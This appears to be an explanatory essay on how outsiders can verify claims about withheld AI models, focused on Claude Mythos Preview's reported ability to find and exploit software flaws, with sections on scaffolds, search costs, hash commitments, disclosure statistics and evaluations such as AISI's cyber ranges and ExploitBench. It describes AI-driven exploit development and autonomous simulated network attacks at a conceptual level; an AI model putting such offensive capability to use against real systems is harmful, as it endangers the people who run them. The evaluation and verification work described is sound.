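# Independent replication of claims about withheld AI models, and how fast restricted capabilities spread

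## Why claims about withheld models are hard to check

AI developers sometimes announce that a new model can do something remarkable but let nobody use it, or only parties they choose. Everyone else has to check the claim without using the model. The best-documented case began on 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that had turned out to be very good at breaking into computer systems.

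According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the main public announcement, the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video-processing library used by many programs, even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. The model had also linked several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system on most of the world's servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

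Anthropic said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, for defensive work under a programme named Project Glasswing. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for these participants, who would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output once the credits ran out. In June the company opened the programme to about 150 more organisations. By then, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In October it moved the members into a wider, three-tier scheme of vetted access. Anthropic's own staff had worked with an early version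 since 24 February, and the company reported in a risk assessment that they used the model heavily for coding and for generating data.

Anthropic restricted the model because the same skills serve attack and defence. In the system card, which reports the developer's tests of the model, Anthropic wrote that broad availability could speed up attacks and that it had chosen to put defenders first. It added in a footnote that the decision was not based on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Outsiders therefore have no published threshold to check the decision against and can only try to check the factual claims behind it.

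Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview are hard to check, as the company conceded. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the technical post that accompanied the announcement, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers, and that withholding them made some of their claims difficult to verify. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, complained that the public saw a "highlight reel" of successes without knowing how often the model had raised a false alarm. Anthropic did report that contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But those reports had already passed through Anthropic's own triage, and the figure doesn't show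 how many bad reports the triage had removed. A few outsiders, including the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the model directly, while everyone else had to rely on documents. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found an improvement over earlier models.

Withholding a model from all public use used to be rare. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi could think of only one earlier case, GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld at first. By late 2026 it was happening repeatedly. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described worries among staff at both companies that some of their models might never be fit to release. On 5 December, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026) reported that unreleased models from both companies had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics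 that encrypts information online.

### The model and the software around it

Most commercial models are closed, which is less restrictive than being withheld. Anyone can use a closed model, but only through the developer's service, where the developer can refuse requests, monitor use and ban accounts. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produces), run the model on their own machines and modify it, for instance by training it to stop refusing requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones, and recommends judging their risks on the assumption that someone will retrain them for harm. A restriction like Anthropic's may therefore become less effective when a rival releases an equally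 capable closed model, depending on how well the rival guards it. If the equally capable model is open-weight, the restriction no longer keeps the capability from anyone who can run the model, and nobody can recall the weights.

The results of 7 April came from both an underlying model, which is the trained network itself, and a scaffold around it. The scaffold, also called a harness, is software that gives the model tools, supplies its prompts, splits up the task, retries failures and checks results.

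Anthropic described its scaffold as simple and had used the same one with earlier models. Carlini and colleagues put the program under test and its source code in an isolated container with no internet connection. There they ran Mythos Preview in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, identified places where it might fail and ran the program to test them. It then either reported that it had found nothing or produced a bug report and a demonstration. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file to avoid all finding the same bug. To save effort, the researchers first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting, and they started with the highest-rated files. A fresh copy of the model then assessed whether each reported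 bug was real and important. Human contractors checked the most severe findings before Anthropic contacted the software's maintainers.

Even this short recipe contributes to the results, since its ranking, parallel runs and final filter would help any model. For memory errors, which make up most of the published examples, the researchers also had AddressSanitizer, a standard tool that separates real errors from imagined ones almost perfectly. Knowing only that Mythos Preview found a bug, nobody can tell what another model would have found in the same harness. Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system matters more than the model, citing tests in which cheap public models recovered much of the published analysis. His company, AISLE, operates such a system, so he has a stake in the answer.

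### Finding a flaw and using it

Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working way to do something the system should forbid, such as running an attacker's own code. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns against conflating the two, since an attacker needs both. Readers can also easily mistake a proof of concept, which is a stage between the two, for a working exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept shows that someone can reproduce or reach a bug, but not that an attacker could do any harm with it.

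Anthropic's own results show that finding a flaw is different from being able to exploit it. Mythos Preview found the FFmpeg flaw, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from it. The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart, but failed to exploit it. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them. Its successful Linux attacks required the attacker to already have an account on the machine.

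Mythos Preview also built exploits for flaws it had not found. The researchers gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 as promising, and more than half of its attempts to exploit those succeeded. In a similar test on the Firefox browser, it started from crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had discovered. It succeeded 181 times, whereas Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Anthropic noted in the system card that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, and that the test left out the browser's process sandbox, one of its main defences. The figure of 181 is therefore a good measure of reliability, but not a count of separate ways into Firefox.

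### Five claims in one announcement

The announcement makes at least five claims: that the model finds flaws, that it builds exploits, that it does so with little human help, that it does so at a stated cost, and that no available model can match it. The cases above already separate finding flaws from exploiting them, and each of the other three claims can also be false independently of the rest.

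It can be hard to tell how much humans helped a model. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that gives a stranger on the internet full control of a server, and nobody intervened after the first request. An outside company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. In some of the more alarming browser attacks, Mythos Preview built the first exploit alone, and Anthropic's staff then worked with it to make the attack more severe. Anthropic's employees also overrated the model's autonomy in the first weeks of internal use, when they credited it with several major contributions to AI research. When Anthropic followed these up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller or different in kind, and that in some cases what looked like a discovery was a plan that a human had specified and the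 model had reliably carried out.

Cost is also hard to judge because it depends on what one was looking for. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total, or under $20 a run on average. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say that figure only makes sense in hindsight. If a run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a searcher should expect to pay *c*/*p* for a success. One success in a thousand runs at $20 each gives about $20,000, though a single success allows only a rough estimate of *p*. The same runs also produced several dozen lesser findings, so the cost per finding of any kind was some hundreds of dollars. These figures exclude the contractors who checked the results. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, the claims about discovery and exploits would be unaffected, and a hostile state could still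 easily afford the search.

The case for restricting access rests on the remaining claim, that no available model can match the withheld one. The relevant measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, closed models or some other point of comparison. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies this idea to the release of open models, and one of its worked examples is automated vulnerability detection. Attackers already had fuzzers, which bombard a program with generated inputs until it crashes, and free tools for testing whether systems can be broken into, and the paper judged the marginal risk of the open models of the time to be low.

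The case for withholding a model also depends on how much more it can do than public models. If Mythos Preview can find and exploit flaws cheaply and without help, but a public model can too, withholding it takes nothing from attackers, while defenders outside the programme lose a tool. If it needs a fair amount of help and costs more than Anthropic said, but no public model comes close, withholding it still denies attackers something. Being better than public models is not enough to justify withholding, since the model must be better at something dangerous. The case can also be weakened without disappearing, as when a public model does the same job but costs ten times as much.

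The result of a comparison also depends on which skill is compared. In the week of June when Anthropic released Mythos 5, a modestly stronger successor, Epoch AI reported a clear jump in exploit development. Whether bug discovery had also jumped was unclear, because Project Glasswing had paid for much more searching. Cheng and colleagues name exploit development as one of the primary motives for the restriction, so even good evidence that public models can find the same bugs does not address the stronger part of Anthropic's argument.

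The restriction makes this comparison the hardest to test, because a fair test runs both models on the same task in the same scaffold and most outsiders have access to only one of them. The April post is of limited help, since it compares Mythos Preview numerically only with Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, not with other companies' models.

### What depends on the answers

An announcement of this kind raises three questions. Is the claim true? How much of the result is due to the model rather than the scaffold, the money and the people? And how soon will others have the same capability despite the restriction?

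What a company should do now to defend its software depends on the answer to the second question. If public models in a decent scaffold already find serious flaws, the company has no reason to wait for an invitation to Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues, who found high- and critical-severity flaws with Opus 4.6 almost everywhere they looked, give the same advice. How fast the company must make repairs depends on how long the restriction lasts. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think tank's briefing for policymakers, cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations that run industrial control systems applied patches monthly or more often; in most sectors the usual interval was a quarter or longer. An operator that patches quarterly could complete two rounds during a six-month restriction.

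Governments have to decide how much to rely on what developers say about their models. IAPS observes that most evaluations of AI hacking ability, including those of Mythos Preview, rest mainly on developers' own reports, and wants the US government to build its own capacity to test models. Schneier on Security calls for independent audits and mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures. It also matters how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, because controls on models, or on the chips that train them, restrain an adversary less if good software around a weaker model provides much of the capability.

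Forecasts of the delay predict different events. In the spring of 2026 IAPS took Chinese AI to be about seven months behind American AI and inferred that adversaries could reach the level of Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available within six to twelve months, between November 2026 and May 2027. The dates overlap, but a foreign laboratory can have such a model long before the public can use one. A forecaster must also choose which of the five claims a later model has to reproduce. If recognising the flaws is enough, Fort's results suggest that the delay was already close to zero for some of them on the day of the announcement. His results do not show whether the models he tested could produce a working exploit against a fully defended target without human help, because he gave them the relevant code in advance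 and never asked them to carry out an attack.

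## Checking the results a developer publishes

Fort did not need access to Mythos Preview for his tests, because Anthropic had published a few flaws in enough detail for anyone to study. Outsiders can check some published results for themselves, such as a repaired bug or a mathematical proof. Other results require progressively more trust or more guesswork about causes: sealed reports, verdicts from experts who have seen the withheld details, and statistics from companies that used the model.

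### Repaired flaws and machine-checked proofs

A repaired flaw in open-source software is fairly easy to check. The old and new code are both public, so a skilled reader can reproduce the error in the old version and confirm that it is gone from the new one. The 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw could be checked this way before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, because the FreeBSD project issued its advisory on 26 March 2026.

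It is harder to establish which model found that flaw. The advisory credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" and names no model, as the critical blog flyingpenguin pointed out. A user in the FreeBSD forum thread *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude* attributed the find to Mythos Preview, based on Anthropic's post of 7 April. flyingpenguin suspects that an earlier Claude model found it. The dates don't settle the question, because by late March Anthropic's staff had both an early Mythos Preview and its predecessors. A patch also doesn't show how many runs failed, how much the search cost or how much a person helped.

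A patch doesn't prove that the model was the first to find the flaw. Working for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* and found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

Mathematics offers a cleaner test. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of a table of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns. To compute the permanent from its definition, one picks one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products for every possible choice:

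perm(*A*) = Σ<sub>σ</sub> *a*<sub>1,σ(1)</sub> · *a*<sub>2,σ(2)</sub> · … · *a*<sub>*n*,σ(*n*)</sub>

Here σ runs over all possible choices. The determinant is the same sum with half of the products subtracted, and a computer can find it quickly. The new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in *n*.

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A Lean file contains the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and a small core program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules. Readers therefore do not need to trust the model or understand the argument, but they do need to check that the formal definitions match what mathematicians mean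 by VP and VNP, and that the file assumes no extra axioms. These checks usually take much less time than reading the proof.

The Lean proof is the strongest published evidence about a withheld model, but it shows only that the theorem is true. Lean would accept the same file if the model had needed ten thousand attempts or if a mathematician had supplied the key idea. One success in an unknown number of attempts is also not enough to estimate how often the model would succeed on the next problem.

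### Hash commitments

For some of the flaws that they kept secret in April, Carlini and colleagues published hash commitments. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same string, while a change of one letter gives a completely different one. A commitment takes four steps:

1. The developer writes the secret report or exploit as a file, *m*.
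2. The developer computes the hash *h* = H(*m*) with a public function, here one called SHA-3, and publishes only *h*.
3. The developer tells the software's maintainers about the flaw in private and waits for a repair.
4. The developer publishes *m*, and anyone can compute H(*m*) and compare it with *h*.

This works because nobody can feasibly work backwards from *h* to a long and detailed *m*, so the published string doesn't help attackers. Nor can anyone feasibly produce two files with the same hash, so the developer can't substitute a better report later. The April hashes are 224 bits long, so finding a file that fits a given hash would take about 2<sup>224</sup> guesses. A dishonest developer could instead try to prepare two files with the same hash in advance, but that would take about 2<sup>112</sup> guesses, far beyond any existing computer.

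If the released file's hash matches the published one, the file existed by the time the hash was published, and whoever published the hash presumably had it. The file may still be wrong. Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the committed files could, for all a reader knows, be empty. A match also doesn't identify the author, because the hash depends only on the file's contents. The same report would produce the same hash whether it was written by Mythos Preview, an older model or a human contractor, or bought by a company from somebody else.

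Anyone who makes commitments can also choose which ones to open. A forecaster could publish the hashes of a hundred predictions, open the three that came true and stay silent about the rest. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments a developer has made and what happened to each one.

The April post contains fifteen hashes of documents about security flaws and exploits. These include browser exploits, attacks that give an ordinary user control of a machine, a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and several weaknesses in cryptography libraries. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. By 17 July it had published none of the fifteen documents, not even the one on a certificate flaw that had become public on the day of the announcement. This did not necessarily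 break the promise, because the deadline for a flaw reported on 7 April was 20 August.

Some published flaws may already match the April hashes. By November, Anthropic was listing a published flaw in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, that let a guest system write outside its permitted memory on the host. This resembles the flaw behind one of those hashes, but only the original file could confirm the match.

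In May Anthropic started a much larger ledger of commitments, separate from the first fifteen. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a structured file with the project, the flaw's location, a description, steps to reproduce it, severity ratings and a second hash for the demonstration. Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. This partly solves selective opening, since readers can count the withdrawn entries, but they cannot read those that Anthropic withdrew before opening them.

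The ledger's dates are also a weakness. According to Anthropic (2026), the date beside each hash comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day anyone computed the hash. To prove that the company had the hashed material by a given date, an outsider has to rely on the first public copy of the ledger that includes the hash.

Anthropic has opened few of these commitments. In June, Garrity counted 27 repaired findings and ten that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being opened (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, 2026). That month, Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to take the rest on trust. About five months after the launch, Garrity found 2,736 entries, of which 202 were marked as fixed, across 113 projects, and another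 245 were withdrawn. The ledger names a project only when Anthropic opens the entry, so Anthropic had opened about 200 commitments by then.

Garrity thought the larger number of withdrawals cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the reviewed findings were real. The inference is weak, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to the report changes its hash. By 2 November the ledger held 7,349 hashes. Anthropic doesn't say how many have been opened, but it listed 95 public catalogue records covering 91 separate findings.

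### Confidential review

Until a developer opens a commitment, outsiders can't tell whether the hidden result is correct, and the developer may never want to publish a really dangerous result. The developer can instead show it to a few qualified people and let them announce whether it is correct.

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other is a new attack on shortened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affects any system in use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and consulted academics before it published. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* put the computing cost at about $100,000 for each result and described a follow-up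 attack on a shortened version of another cipher, LEA, that recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer. An attack like that hardly needs a reviewer, since anyone with the program can run it on a test key and check whether it recovers the right one.

The results Anthropic published on 30 November were harder to judge. They came from an internal Claude model and concerned lattice cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of finding certain points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Many governments and companies are moving to it because they expect quantum computers to break older methods. The main result is a quantum attack on problems about lattices with extra algebraic structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

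Lean had checked the proofs, but people still wanted to know whether the attack worked against the systems they were installing. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for key exchange and signatures. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards. On 3 December the American standards agency NIST said that it had made its own assessment and remained confident in the standards. The papers are public, so other cryptographers can check the panel's conclusion and point out any errors.

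Only a small group of people can check the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December. The companies said in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries separately, but they named no algorithms and kept the methods secret. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

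This confirmation is some evidence for the claim, because a British agency has little reason to flatter two American companies. But the American government had briefed the agency, so its view may not be fully independent of the American one. Both companies also brought forward their switch to the newer American standards to the first half of 2027, an expensive step that they would be unlikely to take just for publicity. The weaknesses are therefore very likely real. The public still can't judge how serious they are, what they cost to find or how much of the work the models did, although the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

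### What users of the model found

Some of the companies and developers whose software Mythos Preview searched reported what happened, and their experience varied enormously.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is at one extreme. Garrity retells lead developer Daniel Stenberg's account that Mythos Preview produced five findings: three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one real vulnerability. OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* adds that the flaw was of low severity and that earlier AI tools had found more in curl. Stenberg and others took the result as a sign that people had already cleaned up the code thoroughly. That explanation has looked weaker since October, when a release notice on Stenberg's site, daniel.haxx.se (2026), announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, one of high severity. Unless most of these came from code added over the summer, the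 spring search missed many of them.

Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reported that Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Mozilla credited AI with 271 of them and rated 180 of those as high severity. According to aiflow's (2026) summary of an Ars Technica report, Mozilla also said that the 271 included "almost no false positives". There is less independent confirmation in the official record, where Mozilla's security advisory credited Claude by name on only three catalogue entries, according to Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026).

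The Firefox figures are still the best evidence from the field that Mythos Preview finds many serious flaws, since Mozilla had to repair every one of them. They are weaker evidence of how much the model added. Security Boulevard put April's total at five times March's, which implies about 80 repairs in March, already about four times the 2025 average. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, and Mozilla confirmed all of them. In a passage quoted in Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April*, Mozilla attributed the jump both to more capable models and to its engineers becoming much better at steering them and filtering out the noise.

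The security company Palo Alto Networks reported more mixed results. It told Axios (*Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities*, 2026) that about 30% of the findings were false positives on average, and that the rate varied widely with the set-up and how much context its researchers supplied. The figure covers several new models, not just Mythos Preview. The company also said the models wrote working exploits more than 70% of the time, but that finding the flaws still took a lot of human expertise.

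Differences in the kind of flaw probably explain part of the gap between Mozilla's false-alarm rate and Palo Alto's. When a model looks for memory errors, it can use AddressSanitizer to discard false alarms before a person sees them. No comparable tool detects logic flaws, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they lost their near-perfect check when they turned from memory errors to logic flaws. Palo Alto described its models as especially good at following the logic of applications, so it may have been searching mostly for flaws that no automatic check could confirm. None of these rates measures how many flaws the models missed.

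Anthropic's numbers have improved since April, when Tom's Hardware objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on 198 manual reviews. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them real. That rate includes flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix and duplicates of known bugs. It may not hold for all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, more than half of them without an outside check, and knew that 629 had been repaired, or about one in eight.

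The announcement's claim to have found thousands of real flaws is much better supported than its claim about how severe they are. The outside firms gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases, almost the same share as in April, but most of those agreements were on flaws rated high. Of the 302 flaws that Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on only 170, or 56%, and lowered most of the others to high. Maintainers' ratings were lower still. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Garrity found that Claude had put 91.5% in the top two grades, while maintainers had put 51.3% there.

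### The rise in disclosures, and who paid for it

If Mythos Preview made flaws easier to find, the effect should appear in the public catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE. The number of serious entries has risen steeply. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 flaws rated high or critical in June and 2,500 in July from 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux project. The monthly record before the Mythos announcement was about 490. The monthly table in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers every organisation that reports to the catalogue, continues the series into the autumn.

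| Month | High and critical CVEs published | Multiple of 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 1,634 | 1.0 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | 1.8 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | 1.6 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 | 2.5 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 | 4.3 |
| October 2026 | 8,492 | 5.2 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 | 4.9 |

The increase is real, but its timing doesn't tie it to one model. Poleg (2026), in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, found that it was already under way in February. Anthropic's early use of Mythos Preview may account for part of the March figure, since the company was reporting flaws before the announcement. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and opened its own programme for trusted partners two weeks later. The catalogue records when an organisation published a flaw, not when someone found it, and reporting practices differ and change. When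 the Linux project began issuing its own entries in 2024, it added thousands for fixes that might previously have had none.

The money available for searching is a bigger difficulty. The $100 million in usage credits for Glasswing participants would, if fully spent, pay for at least 5,000 searches like the one on OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000. Giving defenders the same sum to spend on Opus 4.6 would also have increased the number of disclosures. Carlini and colleagues themselves thought projects new to this kind of search could find many hundreds of flaws with the models already on sale. Epoch AI also warns that part of the rise in disclosures may come from greater interest in looking for flaws.

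A little arithmetic shows how easily a budget can pass for ability. Suppose that a single run finds flaw *i* with probability *q<sub>i</sub>*, and that the runs are independent. A searcher with budget *B*, paying *c* per run, can afford *n* = *B*/*c* runs and should expect to find this many different flaws:

*E* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [1 − (1 − *q<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

A strong model might find a particular flaw once in 100 runs and a weaker model once in 1,000. With 100 runs each, the strong model has a 63% chance of finding it and the weaker one about 10%. If the weaker model costs a tenth as much per run, the same money buys 1,000 runs, and its chance also rises to 63%. The strong model's tenfold advantage per run therefore disappears when both models have the same budget. With a large enough budget, both would almost certainly find the flaw, and a count of discoveries would show no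 difference between them.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what a fair comparison has to hold fixed. Both models would search the same version of the same programs in the same scaffold, and nobody would fix the flaws one model found until the other had searched too. Each would have the same total budget, which would also cover failed runs and the people who weed out false alarms. Reviewers would decide which flaws were real, merge duplicates and rate severity without knowing which model had written each report. The test would have to be run at several budgets, because a model that leads at $1,000 may not lead at $100,000. Mozilla and Palo Alto would also have to record the hours their engineers spent improving the set-up, since both companies said this work mattered. Anthropic came closest to such a comparison when it gave each of its own models one run at each of about 7,000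 starting points in open-source code, which equalises the number of runs but not their price.

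## Tests by outsiders who are given access

A few outsiders had enough access to Mythos Preview to run it with the same scaffold and budget as other models. An evaluator with that access can also choose tasks the developer has never seen and repeat each one often enough to distinguish ability from chance.

Even then, the score depends on how the evaluator counts repeated attempts. If a model has a one-in-three chance of solving each task on any attempt, an evaluator who reports the average would give it 33%, while one who counts a task as solved when any of three attempts succeeds would give it about 70%.

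### An announced score and a measured one

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company reported that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI had collected from mathematicians. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

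The two tests differed in several ways. OpenAI had let the model compute for much longer on each problem, though its December chart also included a lower score close to the one Epoch AI later found. The o3 that went on sale was a different version, tuned for speed and everyday use. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI might also have used a better scaffold. The problem set had also grown from 180 to 290, but that can't explain the whole gap. If the later set contained all the earlier problems, a model that solved a quarter of the original 180, or 45, and none of the new ones would still have scored over 15%.

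OpenAI's figure was probably true of the system it ran, but it was a poor guide to the performance of the model its customers got. OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and held most of the problems and solutions, and its contract kept Epoch AI from disclosing this until around the time of the o3 announcement. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but outsiders couldn't check this.

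### Simulated attacks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already studied more than 30 leading AI systems when it tested Mythos Preview. Its simpler hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. On the two hardest of its four difficulty levels, AISI gives each model about five runs per task, with up to 50 million tokens per run. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

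A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore also built two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, is modelled on a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours for it. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost at least $2,500 at Anthropic's prices for Mythos Preview, before any discounts. In the first round of tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

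The other range, Cooling Tower, involves industrial control systems. Mythos Preview could not complete it at first, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it handles industrial systems. AISI then received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

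Three successes in only ten attempts leave a wide 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because a run that fails at step 30 counts for more than one that fails at step 5.

AISI's results are good evidence that Mythos Preview needs little human help, since the model got through long attacks without any. They are much weaker evidence that it could break into a well-run company. The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had been given access. AISI is now working on simulated networks with active monitoring and incident response. In July, it used its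 tests to estimate that the best-scoring open-weight model it had tested was four to seven months behind the closed frontier.

### Exploits for known flaws

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 test only exploit development. The model receives a flaw that the maintainers have already fixed and must turn it into a working attack on a sealed copy of the unpatched version.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets the vulnerable source code, the patch that fixed it, and 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning followed by one use of a tool. The benchmark splits building an exploit into 16 capabilities, from running the faulty line of code to running code of the attacker's choice. A program checks each capability using new random values every time, so a model can't pass by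 copying a memory address from a published write-up. The program gave no credit to 429 submissions containing fixed addresses.

Every model ran three times on each bug in the same plain scaffold, and Lee and Brumley counted the best of the three results. Mythos Preview reached the top of the ladder on 18 of the 41 bugs. In a second variant, the scaffold sent automatic reminders, such as telling a model to keep going when it stopped early, and Mythos Preview reached the top on 16. Cheng and colleagues count 21 bugs across both variants. None of the eight public models reached the top in either variant. Most of them could crash V8 on at least a dozen bugs, but almost none got past its sandbox, an inner barrier that limits the damage a bug can do. GPT-5.5 reached the top on one bug when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. A week later, the benchmark's scoreboard listed two bugs for Mythos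 Preview's only successful rival, again only in a proprietary scaffold.

All 41 bugs are public, so Mythos Preview could have memorized the answers. The random values rule out the simplest kind of copying, but Lee and Brumley concede that models draw on techniques described in their training data. In one case, memorization looks unlikely. Cheng and colleagues quote a comment in which Lee wrote that he and the original exploit's author had once discussed a plan of attack and dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan, though nothing about it had been public.

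Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of money because prices differ so much between developers. A turn limit favours a model that does a lot of expensive thinking in each turn. An attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, while one by GPT-5.5 cost $51 in the same scaffold and about $10 in Codex. Three attempts at each bug cost about $25,000 with Mythos Preview, or $1,400 for each of its 18 exploits, and about $1,200 with GPT-5.5 in Codex, which produced one exploit.

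The two models cost about the same per exploit, but spending another $24,000 on GPT-5.5 might not have produced another 17. Lee and Brumley found that the weaker models often stalled with plenty of turns left, which suggests that budget wasn't their only limit. Nobody has tested this by giving GPT-5.5 the sixty or so attempts per bug that the same money would pay for.

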